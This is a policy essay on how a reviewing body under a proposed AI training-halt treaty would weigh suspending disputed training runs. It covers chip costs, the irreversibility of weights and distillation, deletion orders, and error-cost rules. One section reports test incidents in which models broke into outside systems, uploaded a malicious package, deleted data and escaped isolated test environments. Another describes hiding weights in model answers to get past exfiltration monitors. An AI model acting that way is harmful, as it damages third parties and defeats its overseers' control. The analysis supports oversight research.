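Under the MIRI draft, monitored data centres may keep running existing models, so a pause in training need not leave the chips idle. The same chips can often both train and run models. A source familiar with the matter told Axios, for *AI's compute wars* (2026), that Anthropic schedules its training around the hours when customers use its models most.

In the spring of 2026, a developer with its own customers would have had plenty of use for spare chips. Anthropic could not keep up with demand, and OpenAI gave up its video model Sora partly to free computing power, according to Tech Brew (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis found almost no capacity left to rent (*The Great GPU Shortage*).

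A large developer could probably use another 100,000 chips to run models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and running models that year, so another 100,000 would have increased its capacity for running models by about 11 per cent. It is less clear that the extra chips would have earned 80 per cent of their usual value. Anthropic's limits on customers applied only from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, or 30 of the 168 hours in a week. At other times, the developer might have to sell the extra capacity cheaply.

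Research would normally be another use for the computing power, but a halt would close off much of that research. The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods and requires approval for any experiment above 10²² FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs that produced released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They found 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released.

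A start-up that makes only medical models has few customers to serve during a delay, so it would have to sublet its chips. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that it could find a tenant, but not immediately or at full price. Parekh reported in *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the rental market, that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, when the going rate was $6.53.

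If a developer sublet its chips at the same 23 per cent discount but took two weeks of the sixty days to find a tenant, it would recover about 59 per cent of their value. For 100,000 H100s, the net cost would be about $175 million, twice the figure in the table. The developer might not find anyone willing to take the chips for such a short and uncertain period. SpaceX's leases require 90 days' notice, which is longer than the entire delay in this example.

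Large clusters may be easier to rent out than small ones. SpaceX rented an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). In late November, Musk said that prices were falling for deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out chips, but if he is right, the developer of the medical model would be renting out its 5,000 chips in the part of the market where prices are falling.

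All these prices are from a market without a halt. If developers had to stop most large training runs, they would move many of their chips to running models, and rents would probably fall. A developer who signed a lease before the halt would still pay the old price while earning less from other work. But the halt would cause that loss even if nobody challenged the exemption. The reviewing body should count only the loss that the suspension adds, valuing the chips at prices under the halt.

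### Stopping before the start or midway

If the challenge arrives before training begins, the developer may be able to postpone its lease. A fixed period for filing challenges would help, because the developer could reserve chips for the day after the period ends. The developer would still not know whether a challenge was coming, and that uncertainty was the pipeline companies' main complaint about Order 871. Postponing is also risky when chips are scarce. A developer that gave up its place in early 2026 might have waited months for another, and it could have lost a deposit. SemiAnalysis's prices for leases of three months or more are based on the renter paying a quarter in advance.

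Midway through a run, the developer is already paying for an assembled cluster, and a sixty-day pause would use up two-thirds of a ninety-day lease. The developer loses no computation if the order gives it time to save a checkpoint, but if the power is cut without warning, it loses the work done since the last one. With hourly checkpoints on 100,000 H100s, that is at most 100,000 chip-hours, or $295,000. If the engineers then need a whole day to test the machines and reload the model, that adds another $7 million, still far less than the $85 million net cost of the delay. Restarting is harder if the lease has expired and the engineers have to adapt the run to different hardware.

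Salaries are a larger cost, but few employees would stop working altogether, because most engineers could move to other projects. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent about a third as much on staff as on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about two-fifths as much in the first half of that year. If every employee were idle for as long as the chips, salaries could add a third or more to the gross cost, but only a small company with a single product would come near that figure.

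The seriousness of a sixty-day delay also depends on the length of the run. Lee (2025) found in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and that by late 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size in a month. A run of a fixed size gets shorter as data centres grow. The training time of the most advanced models, however, has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, because developers have increased computation even faster than cluster speed. Sixty days is a quarter of the planned time for an eight-month run, but more than four times the planned time for the medical run.

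The medical run may take longer than two weeks. The two-week estimate is based on the chips working at half their rated speed, but Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for the H800, a related chip with slower connections. At those rates, the same 5,000 chips would need 20 to 47 days.

### What the developer gains by waiting

Delay can lower the cost of a run that has not yet started. The computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year. It therefore considers runs of more than about nine months wasteful, because the developer would do better to start later with better hardware and algorithms. On the same trends, a run that starts sixty days late costs about a fifth less. For a $425 million run, the saving of $87 million would roughly cancel the net cost of the idle chips.

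An applicant should be free to dispute this calculation. Computing gets cheaper over the long term, but B200 rents rose 48 per cent between late August and late November 2026. A developer stopped partway through a run can apply new methods only to the rest of it. Most importantly, a halt like MIRI's would restrict the research that makes training more efficient, so the more effective the halt was, the less a developer would gain by waiting.

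### Time lost to competitors

When progress is fast, a two-month delay can cost a developer more in lost revenue than in idle chips. A new model earns the most while it is better than the alternatives, which may not be long. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best model that anyone could download in October 2026 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. A developer with a lead of that size would lose almost a third of it in a sixty-day pause if competitors kept working.

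Suppose a model would earn its developer an extra $500 million a month during a six-month lead over its competitors. If only this developer has to stop for two months, it loses two months of that lead, or $1 billion, which is more than ten times the $85 million for the chips. If all its competitors have to stop too, it still earns the full $3 billion, but two months later. At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, that delay costs about $50 million. The $500 million is invented, but the difference between the two cases would be large for almost any profitable model.

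A delay would harm most applicants less under an effective halt, because their competitors could not train above the ceiling either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The risk of losing that lead is a good reason to resist a unilateral pause, but a much weaker reason to resist a suspension under a treaty that also binds China.

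The halt only partly protects the applicant from being overtaken, because other developers may also hold exemptions. If two companies are training models for self-driving cars and a state challenges only one of the exemptions, the other company gains sixty days on its rival. The reviewing body should therefore ask which rivals may continue to train during the suspension. A general claim that AI moves quickly would not be enough to show that the delay harms the applicant. A developer outside the treaty could also overtake the applicant, but training outside the treaty would be a more serious problem for the halt than one delayed run.

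Some developers may not have a launch date to postpone. According to Muppidi's report for the news site The Information, Peter Hoeschele, who works on data centres at OpenAI, said the company's models were essentially in constant training. Suspending such a model's training would leave customers with the existing version, so the developer would lose two months of improvements but could still earn money from the model.

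### Delays to medical and safety projects

None of these calculations includes the people the model would help. If a medical model would improve the treatment of 1,000 patients a month, a sixty-day delay means that about 2,000 patients miss that improvement. The developer loses only its revenue from them, which may be small if a university or a charity runs the project. A delay could therefore do the public considerable harm even if the developer's accounts show little loss.

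The loss to patients depends on what happens after training. Before doctors could use a new diagnostic model, someone would have to test it and probably obtain a regulator's approval. If those steps can begin only once the weights exist, each day of suspension delays the model's use by a day. But if the hospitals in the trial would not be ready for another three months, a sixty-day suspension may cause no delay. The MIRI draft also allows hospitals to use existing medical models, so patients would lose only the new model's improvement over the old one.

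Delaying a safety project can do more harm. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers had a long record of solving problems in controlling AI systems. If that record depended on a disputed run, suspending the run for sixty days could extend the halt by as long for every developer in the world. But the drafters expect the halt to last years, perhaps decades, so that safety researchers do not have to hurry. Sixty days is less than 2 per cent of a ten-year halt, and a single experiment would rarely determine when it ended. The case for speed is stronger if the run is meant to find a fault in a model that people are already using, because they remain exposed to the fault until the researchers finish.

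Applicants have a motive to mention patients and safety even when the main loss is commercial. The reviewing body can test such claims by asking for the start date of the next step, such as a clinical trial, and for evidence that this step cannot begin without the new model. It should also hear from the hospital or laboratory waiting for the model, since the developer may not know how much harm the delay would do there.

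## What cannot be undone once a training run is finished

An applicant can usually estimate what a delay will cost and could, in principle, be compensated for it. A challenger will argue that no payment can undo a finished run, which is roughly what the International Court of Justice means by irreparable prejudice. Whether the challenger is right depends on what the run leaves behind. The developer has the weights, including any copies and checkpoints. It may have used the model's answers to train other models, and its engineers know which methods worked. The model may also have caused harm before its release, because developers test and use their models before releasing them.

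### The argument that a finished model is permanent

The MIRI draft restricts training so that governments do not also have to control the use of dangerous models. Scher and colleagues think that controlling inference (running a finished model) would take more invasive measures. Governments would need to control inference if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research.

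Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, explains in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a few very large data centres before training, but afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Barnett also grades how hard it would be to reverse fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, but losing track of existing chips only difficult.

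These grades are one researcher's judgement, and his institute campaigns for a halt. But his main technical point is hard to dispute. Once other states know that a model exists, a developer that deletes every copy may be unable to prove it. Rival governments would then have to plan as if a copy had survived.

The argument applies only to dangerous models, but Barnett defines these broadly to include models that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm and models that would substantially help in building a harmful one. A medical model that can only read X-rays would not meet his definition, but one built on a general language model might, and nobody can reliably tell before training whether it will.

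Barnett also thinks there are no clear points of no return. Nothing special happens on the last day of a run, and if the finished model is dangerous, the last few checkpoints before it probably are too. A challenger who treats completion as the decisive moment may therefore ask for an order too late.

### Weights and checkpoints

The weights of the largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. That fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of 25 gigabits per second would take a little over five minutes.

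The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1.28 terabytes, enough to hold a model of that size. Someone with a stolen copy could run it without inspectors noticing, though only for a few users at a time. Even a few users might be dangerous if the model could help design a weapon, but undetected use would hardly matter for a model that reads X-rays.

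Ordinary training already produces many copies of the weights, because developers train with many instances on different chips. If the developer of the two-week medical run also saved a checkpoint every hour and never overwrote any, it would have 336 checkpoints by the end.

Complying with the treaty could create more copies of the model, because the technical body's right to ask for checkpoints under Article IV extends to the final model. Inspectors are not allowed to take data out of the building, so the drafters may have meant the body to examine the model on site, but the article does not specify this.

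A thief could be an outsider or the developer itself. Barnett points out that a developer who wanted a secret copy could extract one much more easily than an outsider could. Even tamper-proof training logs might not reveal the extraction, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from a chip's physical side effects, such as its power use.

The authorities may be able to stop a stolen copy of the weights from spreading if only a small group has it, although they could hardly be sure they had succeeded. They can't stop the spread of weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues accept this for models released before the halt, and limit only the further training of those models.

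### Outputs that train other models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable model. It transfers abilities without copying the weights, and anyone who can ask a model enough questions can attempt it.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They alleged, for example, that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. A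 Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, as saying that theft through distillation is part of the reason. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. If he is right, a distilled model gradually falls behind once its maker loses access to the original. This would happen much more slowly under a halt, because few better models would appear.

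Keeping a disputed model private prevents outsiders from distilling it, but the developer can still do so internally. With 5,000 chips each producing 1,000 tokens a second, the disputed model could write five billion tokens of answers in about 17 minutes. Training an existing, smaller model with 70 billion weights on those answers would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is a fifth of the amount above which Article IV requires approval. If a court later ordered the developer to delete the disputed weights, the smaller model would still have some of the disputed model's abilities.

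### What the engineers learn

Once engineers learn from a training run that a method works at full scale, no court can make them forget it. Such knowledge is also valuable enough to steal. Axios reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Developers learn less from a run that only repeats known methods on a larger scale. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques should keep an exempted run from revealing many new ones, but an exemption for research might allow an unlisted technique. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a disputed run demonstrated a new improvement of that size, others could match an older 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model with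 about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, even if the disputed run's weights were deleted. That amount is below the ceiling, so they would need the inspectors' approval but no exemption.

Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments could try to slow its spread by keeping results secret and regularly interviewing the relatively small group of researchers who can advance the field. The interviews would stop working if those researchers moved to an uncooperative state.

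The applicant can reasonably reply that knowledge alone cannot run a model. Anyone using that knowledge to train a large model would still need thousands of chips, and inspectors would be watching those chips under a halt. A stolen copy of the weights, by contrast, can be used the same day.

### Harm before release

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

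Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The other two cases are closer to a disputed run. They involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. A model can therefore do damage before it is finished, and even if its developer never intends to sell it.

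Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The incident with the Opus 4.6 checkpoint happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. If a developer can overlook an incident like this in its own records for seven months, a reviewing body shouldn't assume that a run has been harmless just because nobody has reported a problem.

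Models can also get out without an open connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's 21 July disclosure that several of OpenAI's own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Anthropic also reports that in each of its four cases the model worked alone, kept to its assigned task, and did not try to hide what it had done. The company believes none of the cases would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other case as serious. Such harm therefore seems rare, and disconnecting the model from the internet would prevent most of it.

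The damage is partly reversible. A company can restore deleted records from a backup and change its passwords, but it cannot make someone forget what they saw in the data they copied.

Internal use can also have slower effects. A developer may let a new model write code or plan experiments for the next one. Barnett worries most about a model that can automate AI research, because it could find better training methods through inference alone. If a developer used such a model for several months while a challenge was pending, the model's contributions would spread through the company's software and research, and a court could hardly separate them out.

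### The argument that a finished run can still be undone

A trained model cannot attack a website or design a virus until someone loads its weights onto chips, and a reviewing body that controls the chips can prevent anyone from doing so. On this view, the decisive step is using the model. Finishing the run only makes that use possible, and a court can still prevent it later.

Developers sometimes withhold models they have already trained. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision.

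For OpenAI's customers, withholding the model was much the same as if the run had never happened. It would reassure a challenger less, because OpenAI made the decision itself and could reverse it, and its staff had already run the model to test it. A developer that withholds a model from the public also keeps the weights and the knowledge, and can still use the model internally.

The applicant's better argument is that the weights can stay inside a monitored building. Even if the model has to answer outside questions while the challenge is pending, the operator can slow theft through those answers. An insider could hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of thousands of answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the answers are ones the model should have given. With this check, a theft that would otherwise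 take two days takes more than a year. The method itself only detects hidden messages, but an operator can use it to hold back suspicious answers.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a later version of the detection method that can test the evidence after every answer without producing many false alarms. Across four models, it quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed, the number that determines which of several possible words the model picks. Some attackers who knew the seed sent a few hundredths of a bit per token and went undetected for 250 answers.

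At 0.03 bits per token, smuggling out one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, or about twenty months of output from 5,000 chips each producing 1,000 tokens a second. But 250 answers of 500 tokens each could carry about 470 bytes, enough for a short paragraph describing a new training method. This kind of monitoring therefore protects the weights much better than it protects knowledge of training methods.

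While a challenge is pending, a developer may not need to serve outside users, so inspectors could disconnect the building from outside networks. That makes containment look fairly realistic, provided it starts before the run. If the weights have spent a week on an ordinary network, disconnecting the building afterwards cannot show that no copies exist elsewhere.

### Orders to delete a model

If the challenge succeeds, the reviewing body could order the developer to delete the model. According to *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has used such orders against companies that collected data deceptively, including Everalbum, Rite Aid and Amazon's Ring.

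*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever. The company had ninety days to delete the facial data it had created without users' express consent. It also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app. It then had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, relied on the same kind of statement.

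The orders therefore depended on the companies' word. This may be good enough for the FTC, which aims to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have. A company that secretly keeps a forbidden face-recognition model can't openly sell it, and any employee who knows of it can report it. Under a training halt, however, a secret copy is dangerous even if the developer never sells it. The threat of perjury would also do little to deter a developer whose government wanted to keep the model.

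Ninety days would also be far too long, because a developer needs only minutes to copy the weights or generate enough answers for distillation.

A treaty could still borrow the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part", which would cover a smaller model that the developer had distilled from the disputed one. Without that wording, the developer could obey the order and keep much of the benefit. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, warns of this problem with orders that cover only the source data. If the worst penalty is having to delete the data after using it, a company may find it cheaper to break the rules than to buy a licence.

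Deleting a derived model could be excessive if the disputed model's answers made up a tiny part of its training data. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) discusses ways to remove the effects of particular data from a model. Some methods require the developer to organise the training in advance so that those effects can be removed later. Others only approximate the removal, and someone may have to measure how well it worked. A developer that wants to train on a disputed model's answers before the ruling could reasonably be required to use a method of the first kind. If it doesn't, deleting the derived model is safer.

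### Checking that no copy survives

No one can reliably prove that a file no longer exists anywhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. *The Law of Stop* concludes that outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion, and adds that further training can make a derived model hard to recognise.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could compute a hash of a model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. By comparing hashes, inspectors could confirm that a model is the one the training run produced. The paper estimates that this would take one to four years to develop. It would help inspectors destroy the right file, but they would still not know how many other copies existed.

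It is easier to check whether a copy of the weights ever left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries data in or out and recording a hash of everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have it examined at a facility that keeps it private. If the records show that no weights left, all the copies must still be inside, where inspectors can have the storage wiped or destroyed.

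The design must work for two governments that distrust each other's equipment. The taps are passive splitters in the optical fibres, and the two governments never have to trust the same processor. A separate gateway removes any signals hidden in the data's timing or technical labels. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

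The proposed tap had not been built when the proposal was published, and it covers only data sent over the wires, so guards would have to make sure that nobody walked out with a drive. The records would also have to cover the whole period since the first checkpoint, so installing the taps after a challenge succeeds would be too late.

A halt treaty could make deletions easier to check than they are under American consumer law. *The Law of Stop* notes that an agency can build the capacity to check them through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access and expertise. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors visit the site before the run begins and could set up the recording then.

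### From most to least reversible

The table ranks what a training run leaves behind, starting with what a later ruling could most easily undo. The ranking is for a run that took place in a monitored building.

| What the run leaves | What a later ruling could still do |
|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints that never left the building | Have them destroyed, and verify this if recording began before the run |
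| Models that the developer distilled from the disputed one | Have them destroyed if the developer kept records; otherwise inspectors may not recognise them |
| Damage to outside systems | Order repairs and compensation, but not recover data that others have seen |
| Answers that other developers have used for training | Stop further access, but reach the resulting models only where governments cooperate |
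| The engineers' knowledge | Restrict its use and publication, but not remove it |
| Copies of the weights in unknown hands | Very little |

The order of the table's last two rows, engineers' knowledge and escaped weights, is debatable. Engineers' knowledge is certain to survive, whereas the authorities sometimes recover a stolen copy of the weights. Escaped weights are last because anyone who has them can use them immediately, without thousands of monitored chips.

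The size of the run affects the ranking in two ways. A small model is easier to steal and hide. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fits on a single H100. A model of several terabytes would not fit on the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, unless someone compressed it. But larger models are generally more capable, so the theft of one would probably do more harm. More engineers also learn from a larger run.

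The novelty of the method mainly affects what the engineers learn. If a run uses only approved techniques, they may learn little that others could not learn from published work. If it demonstrates a much more efficient method, that knowledge could belong at the bottom of the table, below the escaped weights, because a stolen copy is one model, while the method could improve every model that anyone trains afterwards.

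Site security matters most for the weights. If the medical run takes place in a rented data centre with an internet connection and no independent records, nobody can tell whether its weights belong in the first row or the last. A challenger would be right to treat that run as irreversible, possibly from the first capable checkpoint. If the developer trains the same model with known methods in a sealed building with independent records, and nobody uses the model before the ruling, a court could still undo most of what the run produced.

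## Weighing a wrongful stop against a wrongful start

When a challenge arrives, the reviewing body does not yet know whether the exemption is valid. It may stop a run that the developer was entitled to finish, so that the developer loses money and time, or it may let an unlawful run continue until the developer has a model that no later ruling can fully undo. American lawyers have a simple rule for comparing these two mistakes. The rule gives useful results for training runs, but the results depend heavily on the figures used.

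### The error-cost rule

The rule goes back to a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf on preliminary injunctions, the American counterpart of provisional measures. Because a judge who decides before hearing all the evidence will sometimes be wrong, Leubsdorf proposed that the judge choose the order with the smaller expected irreparable loss of rights.

Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, reproduces his example. A poor man claims an extra $20 a month in welfare payments. The money would let him buy food in bulk, so it is worth $32 a month to him. The judgment is five months away, and neither side could recover its loss from the other afterwards. The judge gives the claim a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. Refusing the payments costs the man an expected $64 (40 per cent of five months at $32). Ordering them costs the welfare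 agency an expected $60 (60 per cent of five months at $20). The judge should therefore order the agency to pay, even though the claim will probably fail.

Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this reasoning into a formula. For a training run, the reviewing body should order a stop if

p × harm from continuing > (1 − p) × harm from stopping

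where p is the chance that the challenge succeeds. Each side includes only irreparable harm, and harm to third parties counts too.

In Posner's case, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers had broken off its contract with a distributor, which still held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock. The manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages after a trial, so the distributor's loss was irreparable. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the order proved wrong. The appeals court upheld the order although nobody had calculated the distributor's loss, and Posner wrote that the factors "usually cannot be quantified".

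A bond matters for training runs because money can compensate a developer for idle chips. If the challenger had to deposit enough to cover that loss, the main harm left to weigh from a stop would be the lost time. Without a deposit, a developer that wins may be unable to recover its costs from a foreign state, so the whole loss has to be weighed.

The term p is the chance that the exemption is legally invalid. The chance that the model is dangerous belongs in the estimate of harm instead. If an authority skipped an inspection for a harmless model, for example, p is high but the harm from continuing is low.

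### The rule applied to idle chips

In the earlier example, suspending 100,000 chips for sixty days cost about $86 million net. If the challenge has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected cost of a wrongful stop is 90 per cent of that, or $78 million. Stopping is then better only if continuing an unlawful run would cause more than about $780 million of irreparable harm. At a 30 per cent chance, the threshold falls to about $200 million.

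The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the applicant's loss. The figures for lost time use the hypothetical model that earns an extra $500 million a month while it leads the market.

| What the applicant loses in sixty days | Loss | Threshold at 10% | Threshold at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical run, 5,000 chips, 80% of value recovered | $4 million | $38 million | $10 million |
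| 100,000 chips, 80% recovered | $86 million | $780 million | $200 million |
| The same, plus earnings delayed while competitors also stop | $136 million | $1.2 billion | $320 million |
| 100,000 chips, nothing recovered | $432 million | $3.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 100,000 chips, 80% recovered, plus two months of a lead lost to competitors | $1.09 billion | $9.8 billion | $2.5 billion |

Lost time can thus raise the threshold more than any assumption about chips. Developers regard delays of this length as serious. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. Heath (2026) reported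 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also paused its most advanced training efforts in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Both companies evidently thought that waiting could be worth the lost time.

A wrongful stop probably harms an applicant more than it once did. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, sixty days bring as much improvement as fourteen months did before. These figures cover one company's models and one kind of text, but an applicant whose rival is not suspended could fairly say that a sixty-day suspension now sets it back further than it would have in 2024.

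### How easily the answer changes

Mullenix thinks judges should not use the formula at all. She shows that the result in Leubsdorf's example depends on one assumption. If the extra $20 is worth only $20 to the man, both sides have $100 at stake, and the judge should refuse the payments because the claim will probably fail. Leubsdorf seems right about the groceries, since a man who could have bought $32 worth of food loses $32 worth. But Mullenix is right that a small change in the premises can reverse the result while the arithmetic still looks objective.

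For a training run, if the idle chips recover 60 per cent of their value instead of 80, the applicant's loss doubles, and so does the threshold. Each side would choose the figure that suits it, so a reviewing body should try the calculation with both. The disagreement about chip prices matters only if the results differ, in which case the body knows which figure to investigate.

Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, finds a gap in the formula itself. It counts what the loser of a mistaken order suffers but ignores what the winner unfairly keeps. In his example, a company continues research that may infringe a patent. If the judge wrongly lets it go on, the patent holder suffers a loss and the company also gains a head start. Lichtman would add such gains to both sides:

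p × (harm from continuing + developer's undeserved gain) > (1 − p) × (harm from stopping + challenger's undeserved gain)

A developer that continues an unlawful training run might learn a better method, and it would keep that knowledge even if it had to delete the weights. A challenger that wrongly stops a lawful run might gain two months for its own companies to catch up. Some invented figures show how these gains can change the decision. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the run is unlawful, continuing an unlawful run would do $150 million of harm, and stopping a lawful one would cost $86 million. The run should continue, because the expected harm from continuing is $45 million (30 per cent of $150 million) and the expected cost of stopping is about $60 million (70 per cent of $86 million). If the developer would also keep $100 million worth of knowledge from an unlawful run, the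 expected harm from continuing rises to $75 million and the run should stop. If stopping a lawful run would also give the challenger's companies an undeserved $50 million, the expected cost of stopping rises to about $95 million and the run should continue.

Lichtman argues that including both a rival's gain and the applicant's loss is not double counting, because each has its own effect on behaviour. A developer that expects to keep the benefits of an unlawful run has a reason to train under a weak exemption, and a state that gains from delay has a reason to file a weak challenge. This argument is persuasive for a halt treaty because the parties would be in regular contact and would quickly learn which tactics worked.

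Lichtman nevertheless wants judges to concentrate on the merits, which they are best placed to assess. Brooks (2023), in the Washington University Law Review, objects to the way American courts weigh hardship and the public interest alongside the merits. He prefers dropping those two factors to letting them displace the merits, and wants courts to minimise how far their rulings depart from the underlying law over the whole future. Under a halt treaty, this approach would prevent the reviewing body from reopening the parties' decision that a run without a valid exemption should not happen, however profitable it is.

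The advice to concentrate on the merits is sound, because a reviewing body can usually find out whether the inspectors saw the training code more reliably than it can estimate the damage a model might do. The answer is also useful, because raising p from 10 to 30 per cent cuts the threshold by about three-quarters. But the body should still consider the harms, since otherwise a day's pause and a six-month pause would need an equally strong legal case.

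### Tiny chances of catastrophe

The formula works badly when the possible harm is enormous, because it would stop every challenged run. Suppose a challenger claims that the model could contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. With a 10 per cent chance of winning and $86 million at stake for the applicant, the threshold is $780 million. A 1-in-130,000 chance that an unlawful run would lead to the catastrophe would reach it. If the challenge has only a 1 per cent chance of success, a catastrophe risk of about 1 in 12,000 is enough, and nobody can show that the real risk is lower than that.

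The comparison should count only the risk that the run adds before the ruling. Risks that the reviewing body can still remove afterwards, or that would exist without the run, are no reason to stop training now. For example, anyone who wants to misuse a model about the size of the medical one can already download DeepSeek-V3, so a stolen copy of the medical model would add less danger than its size suggests. It could add more if newer methods had made it much more capable.

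Suppose an unlawful run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to the catastrophe over the model's whole life. If the developer trains in a sealed building and may not use the model before the ruling, perhaps 1 per cent of that risk arises early or survives an order to delete the weights, so the added risk is one in a million. Multiplying that by $100 trillion gives an expected harm of $100 million, which is below the threshold at either 10 or 30 per cent. In an ordinary data centre, half of the risk might arise early or survive deletion. The expected harm would then be $5 billion, and the run should stop at either percentage.

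These percentages are guesses, but they shift the argument from a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, which inspectors cannot measure, to facts they can check, such as whether the building has an internet connection.

The reviewing body should also require a claim to be plausible before multiplying its probability by the size of the harm or benefit. Otherwise, the applicant could answer a challenger's unsupported small probability with another, claiming that a safety experiment has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing the same catastrophe. The two claims would roughly cancel out, and neither would help the reviewing body decide. Besides an arguable defect in the exemption, a challenger should have to identify a specific way this run could cause harm, such as training data on dangerous viruses in a model approved for reading X-rays.

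Requiring challengers to support a warning will sometimes exclude a correct one that nobody can support yet, so the reviewing body should ask for an explanation and some evidence, not proof of danger.

### The value of waiting for information

A short stop to find out more may be better than either continuing or stopping for the full sixty days. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in 1974, using the example of wild land that someone wants to build on. If the owner leaves the land alone this year, building is still possible next year, when people may know more about what the land is worth. Once the owner builds, leaving the land wild is no longer an option. An owner who compares only the expected costs and benefits of building today will therefore build too readily, even if the owner does not mind taking risks.

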